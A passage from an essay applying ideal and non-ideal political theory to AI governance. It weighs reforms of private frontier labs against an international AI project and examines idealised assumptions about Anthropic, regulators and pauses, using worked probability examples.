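People who search for the best distant arrangement are also likely to overestimate it. Suppose ten distant arrangements are all worth 6, and a reformer's estimate of each is equally likely to fall anywhere from 3 to 9. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 8.5 on average. The reformer will think one arrangement is better than the others when all ten are equally good, and will overestimate its value by more as the estimates become less accurate.

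The ideal may also change over time. In *The moving global Everest*, Nili argues that our ideal for global politics can become more ambitious, partly because of policy choices that people can make without any ideal theory. If so, reformers who accept losses for the sake of today's ideal may later find that they were pursuing the wrong goal.

Barrett adds that even the best forecasters do little better than chance on social questions much more than ten years ahead. This is less of a problem for AI if the decisions that matter most will come within a few years. But distance in Gaus's model means how different two arrangements are, and governments could set up an institution next year unlike any they have run.

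A long-range ideal also has to be fairly specific. A criterion is enough for ranking two labs, but reformers who share one may still work towards different goals. Barrett imagines three followers of Rawls who accept the same principles. One expects a free market to realise them best, another a welfare state and the third socialism, so they would disagree about whether nationalising healthcare was a step forward. Similarly, two people who want AI development to be as safe as possible might disagree about whether nationalising the labs would help.

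In *Prescribing Institutions Without Ideal Theory* (2012), David Wiens doubts that ideals are a good guide to designing institutions, even when people agree on them. He compares philosophers to architects who pay too little attention to engineering. His example is the philosopher Allen Buchanan's proposal that countries should recognise a new state only if it is minimally democratic, respects human rights at home and abroad, and hasn't usurped a legitimate state. Buchanan derived these conditions from an account of ideal international law. Wiens objects that existing states would have to agree to them, and many have no reason to. Some abuse human rights themselves, and others depend on natural resources from countries that do.

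Wiens would start instead by finding out how existing institutions produce bad results, then look for changes that would prevent them. In a 2015 article, he argued that we can't reasonably expect long-term ideals to guide us to the best feasible outcome. He later accepted that critics of a different argument he made in 2015 were "largely correct". In 2023 he published a new version of that argument, in which he still holds that ideal theory is uninformative for some practical purposes but leaves open whether it is useful for others.

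Applied to AI, this method may well produce its own long-range goal. If labs take risks mainly because each is afraid of falling behind, the remedy has to change the incentives of all of them, including those in other countries. Someone could reach the idea of international control this way without imagining a perfect world. But Wiens's objection to Buchanan would still apply, so the plan would have to explain why the leading country would agree to share control and what would happen to a country that cheated.

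Gaus leaves room for a few reformers to pursue radical ideas while most take small steps. He compares reformers to a manufacturer that has most of its research teams make slight improvements to an existing product. If the firm did only that, it could end up perfecting a product with no future, as Sony did with its Betamax video recorder. So it may also pay a few teams to try radical ideas without knowing whether they will work. Governments could likewise improve the private labs while paying some people to work out how an alternative would operate.

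### Better companies or an international project

One candidate for the distant peak is a single, internationally governed AI project. Governments would do the most dangerous research together, as European governments do particle physics at CERN, and would stop companies from doing it on their own. It is reasonable to doubt that this would be a peak. A project without rivals would have no need to race, but whoever controlled it would have even more of the power that the signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* fear in a single company. Suppose, though, that it would be much better than the best set of private labs.

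Improving the private labs could make such a project harder to achieve. A company that people trust can raise money more easily, and Anthropic's investors could lose heavily if governments took over frontier research. Voters and lawmakers might also worry less once the companies looked responsible, even if they were still racing. Legislation can have a similar effect. A modest law may use up the political will for a stronger one, or it may override existing state rules, as Anthropic's draft bill would.

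But an international project would need skills that people are now developing in private labs. Its inspectors would have to know how to find out what a lab was training, and the evaluators working inside Anthropic are well placed to learn this. The project would also need security against hostile states and an agreed way to decide whether a model was safe enough. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are an early attempt to provide a way to decide this.

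The history of nuclear weapons partly supports both views. In 1946, the United States proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union opposed the plan. Governments later settled for the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 with limited powers of inspection. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, the agency already had inspectors who could check whether countries were complying. So a modest step did make a larger one easier. But international ownership never came, and the superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads. The inspections are hard to blame for this, because the arms race was well under way before they began.

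How much entrenchment reformers should tolerate depends on how good the long-range ideal is and how likely they were to reach it without the reforms. Suppose private development is worth 5 as it stands and 6 with better company practices, an international project would be worth 9, and there is a 30% chance of getting one without the reforms. Leaving the companies alone is worth 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.2. If the reforms change the chance to x, making them is worth 9x + 6(1 − x) = 6 + 3x. This exceeds 6.2 when x is above about 7%, so the reforms are worthwhile unless they reduce the chance of an international project by more than about three-quarters.

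The answer changes if the project would be worth 20. Leaving the companies alone is then worth 9.5 and the reforms are worth 6 + 14x, so the reforms are better only if x is above 25%. Reforms that lowered the chance from 30% to 20% would do more harm than good. People who believe in the steep curve, on which moderately careful labs are almost certain to fail, should find this case more realistic. But if the chance was only 5% to begin with, leaving the companies alone is worth 5.75, and the reforms are better even if they make the project impossible, because they are still worth 6. So critics who oppose reforms because they entrench private labs have to argue both that the alternative is much better and that it has a real chance of happening.

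Reformers can often avoid the dilemma by choosing improvements that don't block later progress toward the ideal. Suppose a lab can admit either evaluators it selects and pays, or evaluators whom a public body selects and who use methods that would work in any country. If both groups would make the lab equally safe this year, a comparison based only on this year's safety would rank the two schemes as equal. Someone with even a vague international project in mind would prefer the public scheme. The ideal helps here without requiring anyone to give up safety now for a distant gain, so it matters little if its details turn out to be wrong.

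Some evidence about entrenchment should come from the details of the reforms:

| Reform | Sign that it helps an international project | Sign that it entrenches private racing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Governments train their own inspectors in the same methods | Companies veto unwelcome findings and cite the evaluators as a reason not to have public inspectors |
| A national AI law | The government can share its powers with an international body | The law forbids stricter rules |
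| Better security | Labs share what they learn with governments and one another | Companies use it to justify training more dangerous models sooner |

Researchers could also test whether good company practices make the public complacent. They could tell a random half of a group about the labs' recent safety improvements, tell the other half nothing, and ask everyone whether they would support an international project. Much lower support among those told about the improvements would be evidence of entrenchment. Researchers could also check whether states that pass transparency laws adopt binding limits sooner than other states do. That comparison would be less reliable, because few states have passed such laws so far, and states that favor regulation would be more likely to do both.

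The companies' commitments are also evidence. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building human-level AI first, and to start assisting it instead. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. A company that made a similar promise about an international project would show that it didn't regard private development as permanent. But the promise would require nothing of the company until the project existed, so it would be more convincing if the company also lent governments staff and computing power to help start one.

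## Idealised assumptions about the labs and their alternatives

The comparison between an international AI project worth 9 and improved private labs worth 6 depends on how the people in each would behave. If the project's inspectors were careless or its member states cheated, it might be worth only 5. So a critic can choose a sensible standard, consider only feasible options, and still reach the wrong verdict by assuming the people involved are more honest, better informed or more determined than they are.

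Making idealised assumptions about labs is a different fault from setting them too high a standard. Someone who assumes that labs will publish embarrassing results because they care about safety is predicting what labs will do, not demanding it, and may be badly wrong. A demand that labs publish every test result may be excessive, but it doesn't say anything false about them.

### Abstraction and idealisation

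The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes abstraction, which leaves out things that are true, from idealisation, which assumes things that are false. She argued in *Justice, gender and international boundaries* (1993) that abstraction is unavoidable, but people can avoid relying on false assumptions. She criticised idealised accounts of state boundaries and personal independence, and tested theories by applying them to poor women in vulnerable economies.

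A description of a lab abstracts from the investors if it leaves them out, and idealises the directors if it assumes they can ignore the investors. If an argument only abstracts from the investors, its conclusion should still hold once they are included. But an argument that depends on the directors being free of pressure fails for any lab whose directors are under pressure.

Some philosophers doubt that the distinction between abstraction and idealisation is sound. Lawford-Smith objected that we can redescribe leaving something out as asserting that it is absent. Hope (2016), in *Idealization, Justice, and the Form of Practical Reason*, replies that this contradicts what O'Neill wrote about the distinction. Someone who doesn't mention a lab's investors hasn't claimed that it has none. Hope also rejects a common misreading, on which idealisation adds something good and abstraction removes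 something bad. A world without slavery has more freedom and less domination, so on that reading we couldn't tell whether idealisation or abstraction had produced it.

In *Abstraction and Idealization*, Favara proposes dropping the distinction as worthless and counterproductive. That seems too strong, since we can often put the missing fact back and see whether the conclusion still follows. But omitting an important fact can do as much damage as stating a falsehood, so a critic shouldn't be reassured just because a description of a lab contains nothing untrue.

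O'Neill also used the distinction against Rawls. In a 1988 address, which appears in O'Neill (2015), she objected that Rawls assumed people to be more independent of one another than any human being is. She thought idealised accounts of justice tend to overlook how vulnerable people are. On her view, people's agreement to an arrangement makes it legitimate only if they could have refused or renegotiated it, and this is harder to secure for the weak than for the strong.

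Idealised assumptions can mislead someone judging a lab, as Anthropic's old severance agreements show. Some departing employees agreed not to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Outsiders who took their silence for satisfaction wrongly assumed that they were free to speak. After Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disclosed the agreements in July 2024, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that their routine use conflicted with the company's mission and that the company would not enforce them.

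### Who gains from a flattering description

The philosopher Charles Mills took up O'Neill's distinction in *“Ideal Theory” as Ideology* (2005) and argued that ethical theories which set aside the actual world in favour of an idealised one serve the interests of privileged people. Such theories leave out domination, exploitation and coercion. Privileged people are the least likely to notice these omissions, because their own lives come closest to the ideal, so the theories can serve their interests without anyone being dishonest.

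Something similar could happen at a lab. An executive who has watched colleagues agonise over a release may find it obvious that the company takes safety seriously, but someone who lives near one of its data centres, or who merely shares the risk of a catastrophe, hasn't had that experience. Still, a description can flatter powerful people and be true. Anthropic gains from a reputation for care, which is a good reason to check whether it is careful but doesn't show that it isn't.

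*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) brought the wider debate about ideal theory into writing on AI. The paper is about software that helps make decisions such as who gets a job or parole. Researchers trying to make such software fair usually started by imagining a fair world, perhaps one in which race makes no difference to decisions. They then wrote a formula to measure the gap between an algorithm and that world, and adjusted the algorithm to reduce the gap.

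Fazelpour and Lipton found three problems with this method. The first is that a narrow ideal can miss injustices. For example, a judge who refuses everyone parole without looking at their cases treats every group equally, but the prisoners still have a serious complaint. The other two problems are familiar from the wider debate. Moving closer to an ideal can make things worse, and an ideal that assumes everyone complies gives little guidance when others don't.

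As an alternative, they turned to the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who would start from people's actual complaints, find out what causes the problem, and ask who can change it. Anderson still uses ideals, but as hypotheses about what would solve the problem. If people try an ideal and the complaints continue, they should revise it.

Later that year, in *Ideal theory in AI ethics*, Estrada (2020) asked why the field had been drawn to ideals. One answer was that researchers from different disciplines can easily agree that fairness is good, but find it much harder to agree on what it requires in a particular case. Another was that the technology industry funded much of the research, and few of the researchers argued for banning a technology outright or examined working conditions in the industry. Estrada offered these factors as an explanation of how AI ethics could flourish while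 changing so little, but didn't measure how much either mattered.

Neither paper was about companies that build frontier AI, and Estrada was glad that AI ethics had largely moved on from the superintelligence scenarios that Anthropic says it worries about. But their method still applies to these companies. Anthropic's claim that good conduct at the frontier starts a race to the top is a hypothesis in Anderson's sense, and the company could say in advance what evidence would count against it.

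### What the case for safety-motivated labs assumes

The argument for having a lab like Anthropic at the frontier relies on the assumptions that the lab's leaders will keep caring about safety when it becomes expensive, that they will judge accurately how dangerous their models are, and that rivals will follow their good example. None of these has to be perfectly true, but the argument weakens as they become less true.

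#### Stable motives

A company doesn't have a single set of motives. When Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, called the company untrustworthy in November 2025, one commenter replied that it isn't the kind of thing anyone can trust, because its executives, employees, directors and investors influence different decisions. Another answered that companies do make decisions, so we can ask whether they keep their word. *Ideal Theory in Social Ontology as Ideology* discusses a related worry, that idealised theories of what groups and institutions are can hide injustices in how they work. In O'Neill's terms, speaking of "Anthropic's motives" is a harmless abstraction, but it becomes an idealisation when someone assumes that the company's most careful people make its decisions.

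Samin's main evidence that Anthropic's priorities have moved is its changed position on advancing the frontier. In March 2023, Amodei said on a podcast that labs shouldn't race ahead or build models far bigger than everyone else's, and should do safety research on models reasonably close to the best. A year later Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said outperformed its peers on most common tests. Samin reports that two early investors had understood Amodei to be promising not to advance the frontier, though some employees have said this was never an explicit commitment. By 2026 the company was arguing that nobody can work on safety from second place. Its aim may have been the same throughout, but anyone who supported it in 2023 because it would stay slightly behind no longer has that reason to support it.

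Samin argues that if Anthropic's leaders were simply learning, their changes of mind would go in various directions, but they keep going in the direction that suits the business. If five changes were independent and each equally likely to go either way, the chance that all five would favour the business is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. But they probably weren't independent, because a single discovery, such as that rivals were catching up faster than expected, could explain several of them. Samin also chose which changes to list, and Amodei's nine costly decisions would make a different list. The pattern is decent evidence that competition has changed what Anthropic does, but much weaker evidence about whether its leaders are sincere.

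Unstable motives would matter less if somebody else could stop the company. Samin doubted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could, because the company's agreement with its investors was secret and outsiders couldn't tell whether directors chosen by the trust had the power to dismiss the chief executive. His doubt looks stronger since the company's share filing, which revealed that founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Samin also quoted a message about raising money from Gulf states, in which Amodei admitted that the prospect of further investment can give investors "some soft power". Amodei proposed that Anthropic see how much it could raise without accepting conditions, and refuse any conditions that investors asked for later.

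Samin's case is less convincing where he relies on anonymous sources. He says that Anthropic worked to weaken and even kill SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and that it did better than other companies only because its own staff pressured it. An employee on Anthropic's alignment team said the claim about weakening the bill was complicated, because the company had wanted a weaker bill with a better chance of becoming law, and called the other two claims false. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the evidence. The AI researcher Richard Ngo complained that "untrustworthy" was too vague, and asked whether Samin was comparing Anthropic with other labs, with companies in general, or with some fixed standard.

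Staff might still act as a check where the trust can't. The same employee keeps a written list of things that would make them quit. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic is full of people who left OpenAI in protest, so its leaders would find it hard to abandon the mission unnoticed.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 tests this check. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, said both cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, so one researcher could raise the alarm effectively.

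Anthropic did not immediately respond to Huamani's request for comment, though it had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when they conflict. The six-week delay in November is a better response to Coxon than Amodei's disputed television remarks, because the company gave something up by delaying.

Coxon had seen both companies from the inside, which makes the testimony valuable, but one researcher can't observe every decision, and many colleagues evidently disagree. Their staying is not strong evidence either, because resignations change who is left. If 30 of a lab's 100 safety researchers think it is reckless and 20 of them leave, the share of worried researchers falls from 30% to 12.5%, although the lab is no safer. The lab then looks more united and has fewer people who would object to the next bad decision.

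#### Accurate self-assessment

The best evidence about Anthropic's judgment of its own risks is Holden Karnofsky's account of the pressure its old safety policy created. He thought that declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, which would have required a pause, would do the company great harm and the public little obvious good. He therefore felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He added that he didn't think the company had made any unreasonable calls.

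Even if he is right about that, the overall assessment could have been badly off. Suppose an estimate of risk comes from multiplying ten factors together, and pressure leads staff to set each of them 5% too low. Each figure would seem reasonable on its own, but the final estimate would be only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of what it should be. Ordinary mistakes tend to cancel out because some are too high and others too low, but mistakes caused by pressure all go in the same direction.

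Karnofsky's solution was to remove the penalty for finding that the risk is high. This may be working, since Anthropic was willing to announce in November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. But a high rating can still frighten customers, investors and regulators. The company also has to recruit its own outside reviewers, and Karnofsky says impartial ones are hard to find because many of its employees have friends in AI safety organisations and some may become large donors to them. Anyone who relies on outside review to correct a company's self-assessment should therefore not idealise the reviewers either.

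#### Rivals who follow a good example

After Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones, so rivals do sometimes copy a safety measure. But writing a policy takes little effort, and Karnofsky expects a company with little interest in reducing risk to abandon its commitments once they seriously hurt the company. He also says that some developers close behind the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity.

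He still hopes that rivals will match the visible parts of Anthropic's work, such as detailed risk reports, if the public cares enough to compare them. This is a more realistic version of the race to the top, in which companies copy what is noticeable and affordable, and it is easy to test. If other leading developers haven't published comparable reports by the end of 2027, supporters of the hypothesis should revise it. They should be no more impressed if the reports appear but no developer changes how it trains models.

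### What the case against them assumes

People who think Anthropic should stop building frontier AI can also idealise. Some imagine a pause that holds, regulators who enforce it well, and a lab that abstains without its staff moving to less careful companies.

A pause among several companies can fail even if each is fairly reliable. Suppose five developers agree to pause for a year, and each has a 2% chance of breaking the agreement in any given month. The chance that all five keep it for twelve months is 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 30%. On average, the pause lasts about 6.6 full months before the first breach or the end of the year, so someone who assumed full compliance would overestimate the delay by more than five months. But a defender of the labs can't dismiss the pause just because it would probably break down, since 6.6 months is still much better than no delay.

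Regulators also work under pressure. Karnofsky has found that people who make AI policy care a great deal about whether a safety measure would slow the industry down, and a pause would. Samin himself believes that AI companies are good at weakening bills. If they are as good at it as he thinks, they will probably try to weaken a law requiring a pause, and then pressure whoever enforces it.

Anthropic opposed creating an independent state agency under SB 1047 partly because the agency would have no firsthand experience of developing frontier models. Samin replied that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, shows that governments can hire people with this experience. That is a fair answer to the objection about expertise, but testing models is easier than ordering a powerful company to stop training them. A realistic critic would expect a regulator to have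 competent inspectors but too few staff and limited political support.

The third assumption, about an abstaining lab's staff, is the weakest, because researchers already move between frontier companies. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a competitor, and Coxon worked at both. If a lab with 1,000 researchers closes and 600 of them join its rivals, the frontier loses only 400 researchers and the rivals become stronger. Karnofsky expects even a temporary pause to help other developers recruit and raise money.

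The new arrivals might also make those rivals more careful. Defenders of Anthropic can't easily deny this if they also argue that conscientious employees make Anthropic act more responsibly. They could plausibly reply that a few hundred careful people have more influence together in one company than scattered among several. But then they have to show that these people shape Anthropic's decisions, and Coxon's resignation suggests that at least one of them didn't think they did.

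### The same realism on both sides

Suppose the question is whether a lab should take part in frontier development or join a pause. An optimist about the lab thinks there is an 85% chance of a good outcome if it takes part, while a realistic estimate is 70%. An optimist about the pause gives it 90%, while a realistic estimate is 65%. The verdict depends on which descriptions we combine:

| | Idealised pause (90%) | Realistic pause (65%) |
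|---|---|---|
| Idealised lab (85%) | Pause is better by 5 points | Taking part is better by 20 points |
| Realistic lab (70%) | Pause is better by 20 points | Taking part is better by 5 points |

The two largest margins come from comparing an idealised option with a realistic one. Demsetz's criticism of the "nirvana approach" applies to the critic who compares the real lab with a perfect pause, and equally to the defender who compares a perfect lab with a pause in which many cheat. When both options are treated the same way, the margin shrinks to 5 points, and a reader could reasonably doubt that the estimates are accurate enough to support either conclusion.

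Idealising both options equally still gives the wrong answer in this example. Comparing two idealised options would suit the question of what everyone ought to do if everyone complied, but a lab deciding what to do next year needs to compare realistic ones. In *Bounds of Justice*, O'Neill holds that practical ethics should serve people who have yet to act, and therefore needs a realistic view of what people can do, how they are vulnerable, and how fragile their institutions are.

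Equal realism means applying the same scrutiny to both sides, even if one side loses more points as a result. In the table, the realistic pause loses 25 points and the realistic lab only 15, which is fair if the evidence against the pause is stronger. A defender who expects government inspectors to give in to lobbyists should also ask whether a lab's safety staff would give in to its chief executive. A critic who expects a company to break its promises when a product launch is at stake should expect the same company to be tempted to cheat on a pause.
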